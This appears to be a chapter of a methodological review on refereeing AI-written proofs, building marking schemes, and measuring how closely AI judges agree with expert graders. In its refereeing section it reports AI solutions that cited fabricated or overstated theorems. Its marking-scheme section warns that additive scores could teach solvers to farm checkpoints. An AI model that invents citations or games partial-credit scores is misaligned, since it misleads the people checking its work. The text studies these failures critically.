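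### Refereeing research-level proofs

The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, had no formal grading. People discussed the solutions online and reached an informal consensus. For the second round, in June, Abouzaid and colleagues copied the way that journals review papers. At least two referees reported on each of 39 solutions by four AI systems, giving the greatest weight to correctness and also commenting on novelty, exposition and citations. Referees could ask one another mathematical questions but had to reach their own verdicts. An editorial board then combined the reports into one decision:

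| Decision | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are readily corrected | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to rescue the strategy | 19 |

The top two decisions counted as a pass. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, covering seven of the ten problems. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six of the nine problems it answered, and a technical fault stopped it from answering the tenth.

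Some referees were unsure where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The editors told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without checking the correction. This test is useful for any panel because it replaces a vague question about seriousness with a decision that referees often make. The editors also ruled that referees could not grade a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions for bad writing or missing citations.

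That second rule mattered a good deal. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands passed even though they closely followed a published paper without properly crediting it. The paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected one of the three solutions immediately. A solution in combinatorial topology also passed, although its reviewers agreed it fell short of publication standards. "Minor revisions" in these results therefore means that the mathematics is sound or nearly so, not that the paper is almost ready to publish.

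According to the editors' written summaries, referees who disagreed were usually choosing between neighbouring verdicts. The hardest case was a solution about matroids, abstract models of linear independence. Its argument depended on a "fact" supported by two citations, but one source proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the solution. The editors rejected it, though either decision would have counted as a fail.

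Other solutions also contained false or overstated citations. One in metric geometry quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contained no such result. Another, on a random differential equation, cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost* everywhere, so there may be exceptions of probability zero. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem, and the referees noted that a non-expert would find the mistake hard to isolate. The solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. A grader with limited time should therefore start with the step on which the proof depends and look up the sources cited for it.

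Correct proofs could also be tiring to read. One referee called a solution essentially flawless but found its technical arguments so tangled and unmotivated that the proof was hard to check line by line. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

The four verdicts did not distinguish honest from dishonest failure. The solution that invented a theorem got the same verdict as another attempt at that problem, which made real progress and clearly stated that it was incomplete. In the third round, whose results came out on October 14, 2026, an incorrect solution could now score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). The penalty reflects the work of reading a wrong proof.

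*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.5 or more counts as correct. Two or three referees again graded each submission. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to half of the problems. The problems and the scoring had both changed, so ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine isn't a reliable measure of progress. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds.

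### Giving graders an AI-written list of issues

If graders mostly disagree because they overlook errors, a model that points out suspicious steps might help. Dekoninck and colleagues tried this after their panel had graded several hundred proofs. They had o4-mini write a short summary of each proof and list up to four possible problems, with the most serious first. They told it to mention anything that might be wrong and not to give a verdict. Graders saw the list beside the proof.

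The graders reported that the lists made them significantly faster and better at finding errors. This is their own impression, and the team gives no figures for time saved or errors found.

The lists could lead graders to follow the model. To check for this, the team also had o4-mini judge proofs and compared its agreement with the human graders before and after the lists appeared. The difference was not significant, so the team concluded that the lists had introduced no bias.

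That conclusion is too strong. Suppose that in every 1,000 proofs, graders now pass 20 flawed ones because the list doesn't mention the error, and o4-mini would have passed them too. This raises agreement by 20 proofs. Suppose they also fail 20 correct proofs because of trivial complaints in the list, although o4-mini would have passed these as well. This lowers agreement by 20. The agreement rate stays the same, but the panel has made 40 new mistakes. The second kind of mistake is quite plausible because the prompt included a warning that if o4-mini found no issues, it probably hadn't looked closely enough.

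The comparison was also not very sensitive. If the panel had graded 500 proofs before the change, agreement with o4-mini could have shifted by about three percentage points without reaching statistical significance. The graders, problems and solvers all changed somewhat over the four weeks, which could have hidden an effect or produced one.

A better test would show the lists for a random half of the proofs and hide them for the rest. It would include some proofs with known errors that the lists fail to mention, and some correct proofs whose lists contain unfounded complaints. The evaluator could then measure separately how often the lists help graders find real errors, distract them from real errors, and lead them to reject correct proofs.

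Until somebody runs such a test, it is safer to have graders read the proof and record a provisional verdict before they open the list. This loses some of the time saved, but it records every verdict that changed. The lists should also come from a model that the grades won't be used to assess. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini wrote the lists and nearly a third of the proofs. The team did withhold the lists in one set of experiments, where o4-mini chose the best of several proofs and its opinions could have influenced both the choice and the grade.

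## Writing a marking scheme that reduces disagreement

A panel can agree in advance to forgive a skipped routine step and to fail a proof that assumes its key claim. Graders who award points must also agree on how many points a partial solution earns, which depends on the problem. A marking scheme sets those points before grading starts.

### The parts of a scheme

Ma and colleagues' scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, outlined earlier, has the usual parts, but it is easier to follow alongside the proof. The problem gives a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The solver has to prove that P has a root that is not real. The reference solution supposes that every root is real and reaches a contradiction in four steps:

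1. Any k + 1 of the roots give a smaller polynomial with the same properties, so it is enough to treat the case n = k + 1.
2. Leaving out one of the n linear factors of P at a time gives n polynomials, each with a zero coefficient. Their first and last coefficients can't be zero. That leaves n − 2 positions, so two of the polynomials have a zero in the same position.
3. Let Q be the product of the factors that those two polynomials share. Comparing coefficients shows that Q has two zero coefficients in a row.
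4. A polynomial with two zero coefficients in a row can't have only real, distinct roots (the lemma). But every root of Q is a root of P, so its roots are real and distinct.

| Part of the scheme | What it contains for this problem |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints, which add up | 1 point for step 1, 2 for step 2, 2 for step 3, and 2 for the lemma (1 for a partial proof of it) |
| Caps | At most 6 if the solver doesn't justify step 1, 5 if the lemma is flawed, and 3 if the solver stops after step 2 |
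| Deductions | 1 point for a minor gap, such as not using the fact that two roots differ |
| Work worth nothing | Naming theorems, trying specific examples, assuming n = k + 1 without a reason, or noting that no root is 0 |
| Other valid routes | Full credit for either of two standard proofs of the lemma |

A deduction suits a small fault in an otherwise valid argument, while a cap suits a fault that leaves the theorem unproved, because a cap limits the score no matter how much of the other work is good. The list of work that earns no points keeps graders from giving a point out of kindness for something that only looks like progress.

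The scheme includes few alternative methods, so the instructions to graders need a general rule for marking the others. Ma and colleagues asked AI judges to match each step of a different valid method to the checkpoint with the same logical role and award that checkpoint's points.

### Scoring a nearly complete proof

Suppose a solver completes the first three steps and then argues:

> Differentiate Q until its two neighbouring zero coefficients become the constant term and the coefficient of x. The result is a multiple of x², so it has a double root at 0. This is impossible, because Q has no repeated roots.

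The last sentence is wrong. The polynomial with the double root is a derivative of Q, and a polynomial without repeated roots can have a derivative with one. For example, x³ + 1 has no repeated roots, but its derivative, 3x², has a double root at 0. The solver forgot to use that the roots of Q are real. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative has a root between any two neighbouring real roots. So if the roots of Q are all real and distinct, the roots of its derivatives are too, and a double root is impossible.

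The solver earns 1 + 2 + 2 points for the first three steps and 1 point for a partial proof of the lemma, which makes 6. The cap for a flawed lemma then lowers the score to 5.

Trying the scheme on this proof exposes two weaknesses. A solver who stated the lemma without trying to prove it would also get 5 points, so the cap cancels the credit for the partial proof. The word "flawed" is also unclear. If the solver had proved one case of the lemma correctly and left out the others, one grader might apply the cap and give 5 points, while another might not and give 6. Dropping the cap would fix both problems, as would giving the lemma either 2 points or none.

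On a pass-or-fail scale, the proof passes if the cut-off is 5, as in the Open Proof Corpus, and fails if the cut-off is 6 or 7. The four levels of IMO-Bench (7, 6, 1 and 0) do not include a 5. A grader who thinks the missing appeal to Rolle's theorem is a minor error would choose "Almost" and give 6 points. Another who thinks the lemma is central to the problem would choose "Partial" and give 1. Their scores could differ by 5 points even if they agreed about every line of the proof.

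### Points that don't add up

The scheme for this problem adds up the points for its checkpoints, which olympiad graders have often avoided doing. Evan Chen explains why in *Guidance for problem captains* (2025), written for graders at the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO). Traditionally, a contestant who has essentially solved the problem gets 5 to 7 points and everyone else gets 0 to 2. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare. A contestant's total is then roughly seven times the number of problems solved, and depends little on the details of each scheme.

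The points for separate parts usually have to total less than 7 to keep the two groups apart. If a problem has two halves, a solver might get 2 points for either half alone and 7 for both, which graders write as "2 + 2 = 7". For one hard geometry problem, four steps were worth 1, 1, 2 and 0 points separately, but USEMO graders gave 7 points for all four together. A scheme may also list several opening observations and award points for only the most valuable one. Deductions needn't match checkpoints. A proof that is complete except for the base case of an induction might lose 1 point, but proving only the base case might earn nothing. Chen therefore advises scheme writers to state how the items combine.

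This choice can matter more than any detail of the mathematics. In the ProofBench scheme, a solver who does everything except the lemma gets 5 points. An author following Chen's approach would first ask whether that solver had essentially solved the problem. If not, the same work would earn about 2 points. Chen also describes differences between contests, with American olympiads giving among the least partial credit and the IMO giving more.

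Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, argued in *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024) that additive schemes reward the wrong behaviour. Contestants who have seen enough of these schemes learn to hunt for easy points, for instance by working out special cases with no intention of solving the problem. Chen imagines two students who both consider using coordinates on a geometry problem. One sees that the calculation is hopeless and stops, while the other fills five pages before giving up. Partial credit for the unfinished calculation would wrongly reward the second student.

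Chen acknowledges the usual objection to strict marking schemes, that low scores discourage students. Strict schemes also hide differences between unfinished proofs, which matter to anyone tracking weak models or students. But the argument about incentives probably applies to AI solvers too. Training a model on additive scores rewards it for collecting checkpoints, even if it never finishes a proof.

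### How many levels

Reducing the number of levels gives graders fewer ways to differ but makes each difference larger. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had people grade 90 AI-written olympiad proofs on a scale of 1 to 4. They avoided the 0 to 7 scale because they expected it to cause more inconsistency and take much more work, though they didn't measure either effect. Their third level covers solutions that omit one non-trivial part and would earn 4 or 5 points at an olympiad. The imagined proof fits this level well but falls between two levels of IMO-Bench. Both scales have four levels, so the number of levels alone is a poor guide to how hard a scale is to use.

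Ma and colleagues graded ProofBench proofs on the full scale from 0 to 7. When two experts' scores differed by more than 1 point, they had to discuss the proof and agree on one of four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1 to 3), nearly complete (4 to 6) or fully correct (7). An evaluator can use the same approach to get detailed scores without long arguments over a single point.

Fine-grained scores are most useful for choosing between proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then had AI judges pick the best one. Experts gave an average of 4.14 points to the proofs picked by a judge that scored from 0 to 7, and 2.48 to those picked by a pass-or-fail judge. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A pass-or-fail judge can't rank two proofs that both pass or both fail. The 0-to-7 judge also used the median of five runs, so the scale may not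 explain the whole difference.

A coarser scale doesn't make an AI judge less lenient. When Gonzalez and colleagues asked for pass-or-fail verdicts on university-level proofs instead of scores on a six-level scale, they found the same patterns of leniency. They also cite Li and colleagues, who reported in 2026 that AI judges agree best with people on a scale of 0 to 5. That finding is about AI judges in general, so it is a weak reason to change a scale for proofs.

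### Allowing for other routes

Chen recommends a separate scheme for each main approach to a problem. The grader scores the proof under every scheme that might fit and keeps the highest score, without adding points from different approaches.

The theorem that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p above 3 can be proved by factorisation or by remainders. The earlier scheme for the factorisation proof gave 1 of its 7 points for the factorisation itself. A scheme for the proof by remainders could give 3 points for finding the eight possible remainders of p, 1 for explaining why only the remainder matters, and 3 for checking all eight cases. A solver who factorises p² − 1, lists the eight remainders and then stops gets 3 points, the higher of the two scores. The scores aren't added, because a total of 4 would be credit for more than half a proof, and the solver hasn't done that much by either route.

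Some solvers will still do something that no scheme covers, and Chen thinks trying to foresee every strange solution is pointless. A scheme only has to settle the score of most ordinary papers, and one person per problem should decide the remaining cases so that they all get the same treatment.

Mahdavi and colleagues automated the use of separate schemes. Their system, also called RefGrader, works in five steps, each a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

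1. It sorts known solutions from an online forum into groups by approach.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof.
3. It breaks a solution from that group into its main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among them.
5. It looks for errors in the proof and scores it against the resulting scheme.

The system needs to group the solutions and write the schemes only once per problem, which keeps the cost down.

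Mahdavi and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the points. One gave more points to ideas that were harder to think of. Another gave points for reaching milestones, by any method, where a milestone is a statement equivalent to one in the known solution. On proofs from MathArena, scores under these two designs differed from the human scores by 1.33 and 1.26 points on average, compared with 1.49 for the plain version. Combining the designs removed the gain, with an average difference of 1.50. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the designs conflict because an idea's difficulty depends on the approach taken, while different approaches may reach the same milestone.

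The experiment doesn't show whether separate schemes are better than a single one for all approaches, because every version with a scheme first matched the proof to a group of solutions. In October 2026, *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* used the same method with three judges, whose combined scores correlated at 0.80 with human grades on 90 proofs. This result supports the method as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping.

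### Testing the scheme on real proofs

Chen advises anyone drafting a scheme to try to solve the problem before reading the official solution and some contestants' attempts. For each approach, they should then list the milestones, weaker versions of them, claims that contestants might guess without proof, and likely mistakes in otherwise complete solutions. They should test these items on a few randomly chosen papers. Last, they should decide how many points each item is worth, in discussion with the people grading the other problems, so that all the problems are graded equally generously.

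Chen prefers items such as "1 point for applying theorem Z to X and concluding Y" to items such as "1 point for mentioning theorem Z". The first wording rewards progress, and graders can apply it more consistently because they can check whether the proof contains that conclusion.

Poulsen, Gertner and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of Learning from Proof Blocks Versus Writing Proofs*, show what such testing can achieve. They needed to grade more than a thousand induction proofs by students, and began with a rubric that their department already used. They edited it to remove as much personal judgment as possible. Three of them independently graded two proofs, then met with a fourth colleague to settle differences and revise the wording. They repeated this with more proofs until they had seven items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points:

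- identifying the base case
- proving the base case
- stating the induction hypothesis
- giving the range of numbers to which the hypothesis applies
- stating the goal of the induction step
- breaking the expression for k + 1 into one for k
- applying the hypothesis

After the last round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, just above the usual threshold of 0.8, so they let one person grade each of the remaining proofs. Poulsen, Chen and colleagues reused the rubric with four graders and got an alpha of 0.88 in a later study of the same teaching software, *Measuring the Impact of Distractors on Student Learning Gains while Using Proof Blocks* (2023).

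These are good results, but the first figure comes from only 8 proofs and the second from 20, all for the same two kinds of exercise. The researchers didn't measure agreement under the old rubric, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the rewording and how much from practising together. Newcomers may also do less well with such a rubric than the people who wrote it. For example, some of Zhao and colleagues' graduate students read a similar rubric differently from the researchers, despite having plenty of graded examples.

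A fixed rubric suits induction proofs because most of them have the same parts. Olympiad problems have little in common, so graders need a new scheme for each one.

### What an AI judge gains from a scheme

Ma and colleagues compared four sets of materials for AI judges on ProofBench. One set contained only a general rubric, which described what a proof worth 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7 points looks like. Another added a reference solution. The other two replaced the general rubric with the problem's marking scheme, either alone or with the reference solution. The table gives the mean absolute error in points:

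| Judge | General rubric | General rubric and reference | Scheme | Scheme and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

All six judges did better with a scheme than with a reference solution. DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from the reference, but the scheme more than halved its error. A scheme can't make up for a weak model, though. Llama 3.1 70B, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, was off by more than 3 points whatever it was given.

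Five of the six judges seem to have graded worse when given the reference as well as the scheme, but their instructions also changed. Judges with only the scheme had to follow it exactly, while judges with both were told to treat the scheme as advice. When Ma and colleagues gave o4-mini and Gemini both documents with strict instructions, their errors fell to 1.27 and 1.23. The wording therefore explains much of the apparent harm.

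The scheme helps mainly by showing how far an unfinished proof has got. With only the general rubric, o3 overrated proofs worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It also gave good proofs lower scores than it did with the scheme and reference. Its scores were especially inflated on problems it couldn't solve. It gave one proof of a Putnam problem 7 points and called it essentially correct. With the scheme and reference, it found a false inequality in the same proof and gave it 1 point.

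Mahdavi and colleagues found much the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a reference solution or a marking scheme, its scores for the MathArena proofs were off by 2.32 points on average. Giving every proof the average score would have been more accurate, with an error of 1.87. Adding a reference solution lowered the error only to 2.27, but adding a scheme as well lowered it to 1.49. Averaging repeated runs of the simple judge didn't produce a similar gain, so the extra computation can't explain the improvement.

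Even without a scheme, that judge separated complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well. Its main fault was almost never giving less than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress. An evaluator who only needs a pass-or-fail verdict may therefore gain less from a scheme than one who awards partial credit.

### Using the experts' own scheme

On ProofBench, the judges had the same marking schemes as the experts whose scores they were trying to match. To see how much this mattered, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new set of schemes from the same prompt. With a new scheme and the reference solution, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. With schemes o3 wrote itself, the error was 1.20.

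Both figures are better than the 1.33 that o3 got with a reference and no scheme. So about half of the scheme's benefit came from having any sensible scheme, and the other half from having the one that the experts used. This makes sense because every scheme contains arbitrary choices, such as whether a lemma is worth 2 points or 3, that a judge can't work out by reading the proof more carefully.

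An evaluator should therefore give human and AI graders the same marking scheme and publish it with the scores. Otherwise, part of an AI judge's measured error may come from the human and AI graders using different conventions for awarding points. The ProofBench experts could also consult an AI-written assessment of each proof, which may have brought their scores closer to the AI judges' independently of the marking scheme.

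Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the original schemes, although one table in the study labels them "human". Ma and colleagues based the prompt on Chen's guidance. They instructed the model to reserve at least 4 of the 7 points for the main ideas, specify how the items combine, score alternative approaches separately, and apply only the largest deduction. Adding a sample scheme to the prompt didn't help. Two experts compared the results on 36 problems, and both slightly preferred the schemes written without the sample.

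The experts considered about 85% of the final schemes reasonable and of high quality. If that rate holds for the whole collection, around 22 of the 145 problems have a weaker scheme. Their main complaint was that many schemes gave points merely for stating a lemma or formula, which Chen warns against. Some schemes deducted points for small calculation errors although the prompt forbade it.

The AI schemes also tended to give partial credit only for steps in the official solution. For one USEMO problem, the human scheme gave points according to how strong a bound the solver had proved, while the AI schemes gave points for steps towards the official proof. A solver who proved a useful weaker bound by another method could have missed partial credit. A person can easily correct these faults by editing each scheme before grading starts, which improves the grading of every proof of that problem.

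### Strict or flexible wording

Ma and colleagues also varied how firmly the instructions tied the judge to the scheme. The flexible version allowed for other valid methods, the strict version required the judge to follow the scheme, and the minimal version gave little guidance. All the judges had both the scheme and the reference solution. Each cell gives the mean absolute error, followed by the signed bias in brackets:

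| Judge | Flexible | Strict | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.10 (−0.30) | 1.04 (+0.17) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.27 (+0.40) | 1.36 (+0.72) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 (+0.63) | 1.23 (+0.32) | 1.42 (+0.83) |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the strongest judge can use a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer instructions, but the judges' biases suggest a simpler explanation. Strict wording lowered all three judges' average scores by 0.30 to 0.37 points. That helped the two that had been too generous and hurt o3, which had almost no bias to correct.

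Strict wording also made all three judges slightly worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. For Gemini, Kendall's tau fell from 0.53 to 0.48. If a judge's only fault is scoring too high, it may be better to keep the flexible wording and adjust the scores afterwards. With strict wording, a judge may also penalize a proof that takes an unusual route for omitting steps it doesn't need.

Changing the instructions made much less difference than changing the judge or providing a marking scheme. An evaluator with limited time should therefore improve the scheme before refining the rest of the prompt.

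### Do judges ignore the rubric?

Gonzalez and colleagues are more pessimistic about written criteria. On QEDBench, they had GPT-5.2 Pro grade the same proofs under two rubrics. The "expert" rubric accepted steps that a specialist would find trivial. The "course-specific" rubric also penalised solvers who used advanced theorems without deriving them. The judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.69 under the first rubric and 0.67 under the second, with mean errors of 0.13 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that the judge largely applies its own standard of rigour instead of the one it is given.

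The experiment can't show this, because the human experts graded only under the expert rubric. The judge's agreement with them dropped a little under the course-specific rubric. That might well happen if the judge followed the new rubric perfectly, because it would then mark down some proofs that the experts had accepted. But agreement would also be similar under both rubrics if the judge ignored the change.

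The AI judges gave lower scores under the stricter rubric. The average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs fell from 0.957 to 0.926, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.883 to 0.866. These small drops may be about the right size. If one proof in ten used a forbidden theorem and the judge took off 0.3 each time, the average would fall by 0.03. The mean error against the experts' scores could then rise by 0.03 at most, so the observed rise of 0.01 is consistent with a judge that follows the rubric.

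Gonzalez and colleagues also report that the experts often took off 0.5 or more when a solver used an advanced theorem to avoid the main derivation, although their rubric didn't ask them to. If so, the human scores mix the two standards and are an even less reliable test of either. A better experiment would have experts grade a sample of proofs under both rubrics, then check whether the judge's scores changed on the same proofs as the experts' scores, and by similar amounts.

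The ProofBench results are more encouraging, since a marking scheme greatly reduced the errors of nearly every judge. The two results are compatible. A scheme gives the judge information about what a solution contains and what each part is worth, while the QEDBench rubrics differed mainly in how much rigour they required. A judge may find it easier to use new information than to change its standards.

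Han and Kim, whose rewritten clauses made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people, summarise several studies of rubric wording for tasks other than proof grading. Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that in essay scoring and instruction following, representative examples, more context and a separate call for each criterion tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. In a study of rubrics for research tasks, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also found that concrete examples helped, but that having a language model elaborate the criteria did harm. To test whether examples help with proofs, an evaluator could attach a short graded extract to each cap and deduction, then compare the judge's errors with and without the extracts on proofs that experts have already graded.

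## How accurately AI judges match expert grades

A marking scheme lists what an AI judge should reward, but the judge still has to find the errors in a proof. Several teams have tested this by comparing judges' verdicts with expert grades for the same proofs. The best judge agreed with the experts on 54% of proofs in one test and on more than 90% in others. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the judges had to decide, which proofs they graded and what information they were given.

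### One call to a judge

A judging call is a single request to a language model, containing the proof, grading instructions, and usually the problem. It may also include a reference solution or marking scheme. The model replies with text, and a program extracts the grade from it.

Luong and colleagues give all of these materials to ProofAutoGrader, their judge built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They instruct it to find the key steps in the reference solution, check every step of the submitted proof, decide how much real progress the solver made, and choose a score of 7, 6, 1 or 0 points. It writes out its reasoning and ends with the score in a fixed format. For the flawed proof that 24 divides p² − 1, a good reply would point out that 12 is also a multiple of both 4 and 6, and end with a score of 0 or 1.

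In IMO-GradingBench, a separate test by the same team, the judge gets only the problem and the proof. It writes an analysis and ends with one of four words: correct, almost, partial or incorrect.

Gonzalez and colleagues used a more unusual request for QEDBench. Their template has places for a rubric and a proof but not for the problem, so a judge may have had to work out from the rubric what the solver had to prove. The judge had to reply with only a score, then justify that score in response to a second request. The justification therefore can't have influenced the grade, and a model that does no reasoning before it answers would have had to grade the proof without working through it.

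### Leniency on university-level proofs

QEDBench has 272 problems in ten university subjects and more than 1,300 proofs by five models. Gonzalez and colleagues recruited 48 experts and assigned them problems in the areas where they publish. Where possible, two experts graded each problem's proofs independently and a third settled disagreements. Seven AI judges then graded the proofs using the same rubrics. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed for a small oversight but not an actual error.

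| Grader | Proofs passed | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other numbers in their rows.)

GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false acceptance rate of the seven AI judges, but it still passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. About one in six of the proofs it passed were flawed. Llama 4 Maverick passed three-quarters of the flawed proofs, so its pass is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

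DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues describe as the best alignment, but it misgraded about 21 of every 100 proofs. It wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. Because these errors partly cancelled out, its pass rate was less than 5 percentage points too high.

The false acceptance rates don't show how bad the accepted proofs were. Experts gave 0.75 to a proof with one small, isolated error. A judge that gave the same proof 0.9 was only one level too generous, but this counts as a false acceptance. GPT-5.2 Pro's average score was 0.035 above the experts', which could mean that many of its false acceptances were only slightly too generous, but harsh grades on other proofs could also explain the small gap.

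Some judges may have graded less accurately because they were asked for only a score. Gonzalez and colleagues also let judges write an analysis before or after grading, but the judges often described a substantial flaw and still gave a passing or overly generous score. This suggests that part of the problem is deciding how much a flaw matters, though the researchers don't report error rates for these runs.

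The judges' bias also changed with the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored them 0.14 too low and Grok 4 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous, while in complex analysis they penalise proofs for omitting routine steps that experts don't require.

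Some of this shift would occur even if a judge had the same error rates in every subject. If a judge passes 38% of flawed proofs and fails 9% of correct ones, its pass rate will be about 4 points too low in a subject where 90% of the proofs are correct, and about 19 points too high where only 40% are. The solvers did very well in complex analysis and much worse in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 27.3% of problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 9.1%. The judges therefore had many more flawed proofs to pass by mistake in combinatorics.

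This probably can't explain the whole shift, because a drop of 0.14 or 0.15 in the average score is large for judges that fail few correct proofs overall. But the combinatorics figures may also come from as few as 11 problems, since the solvers' pass rates there are all multiples of one eleventh. To compare subjects fairly, a study should report false acceptance and false rejection separately for each subject.

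### Accurate averages, inaccurate grades

Luong and colleagues used ProofAutoGrader to grade 840 solutions by 14 public models to the 60 olympiad problems of IMO-ProofBench. Its average score for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Their results on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 attempts at the same advanced problems, seem to contradict this. The best judge, o3, chose the correct category out of four only 54.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, did so 44.3% of the time, and random guessing would be correct about 25% of the time.

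Averaging explains part of the difference. Suppose a judge's score for a single proof is typically off by 2 points out of 7, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Over 30 problems, these errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. The 14 models' averages on the advanced problems ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 points, so errors of 0.4 would barely change the overall pattern.

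ProofAutoGrader also had a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem, while the judges in IMO-GradingBench had neither. A marking scheme greatly reduces errors in the points awarded, so this probably mattered too, but we can't tell how much each difference contributed because the tests differ in both respects.

The 54% figure also makes the judges look worse than they are for some purposes. Luong and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of proofs from each category, so the collection has many borderline cases. Calling a 7-point proof "almost" correct counts as a failure, just as calling it "incorrect" does. o3's grades were off by an average of about 1.4 points out of 7. A perfect judge would still have been off by almost 0.3 points, because it had to express every grade as 7, 6, 1 or 0.

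When Luong and colleagues tried ProofAutoGrader on 170 internal systems, the correlation fell to 0.87, from 0.96 on 14 public models. Versions of one system may be closer in quality than the public models, and so harder to rank. A developer choosing between two similar versions should therefore expect less help from such a judge than a correlation of 0.96 would imply.

### Passing or failing contest proofs

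AI judges have done better at deciding whether contest proofs pass or fail. Dekoninck and colleagues tested 13 of them on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, where a proof passes if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. The judges had no reference solutions. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs with one reading each and on 90.8% with a majority vote over five readings.

Experts had passed only 36% of these proofs, so a judge that failed every proof would have matched the experts 64% of the time. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse, at 61.4%.

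Dekoninck and colleagues call the best judges human-level because two of their experts agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded. GPT-5 agreed with an expert about as often, but the two rates were measured on different proofs, and GPT-5's has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. Even with a similar agreement rate, GPT-5 may regularly miss a type of error that people catch.

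Adding a reference solution made little difference to these verdicts. GPT-5 fell from 89.3% to 89.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 85.4% to 82.7%. A small model, R1-Qwen3-8B, gained the most, at 4.7 points. This fits the evidence from ProofBench that extra materials help judges most with partial credit.

Training helped that small model much more. After Dekoninck and colleagues trained it on other proofs from the corpus, its accuracy rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, about the same as o4-mini's. It also improved on proofs from elsewhere, though by less.

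In April 2026, Naik and colleagues tested two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models as judges of olympiad proofs from three collections, including IMO-GradingBench. The judges had no reference solution or marking scheme. On the two collections scored in points, only a perfect 7 counted as a pass. Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

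The smaller models were up to 25 points less self-consistent than the leading models over three identical runs. The least consistent leading model was still 7.6 points ahead of the most consistent small one. Letting a model reason for longer made its verdicts more stable. The smaller models also accepted more flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while their false rejection rate differed by only 1.1 points.

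The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. When one of the three prompts told judges to work through the proof step by step and grade strictly, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. Switching prompts changed GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge going line by line may object to a step that a later part of the proof justifies. Reports of a judge's accuracy should therefore include the prompt as well as the model's name.

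### Newer judges on harder proofs

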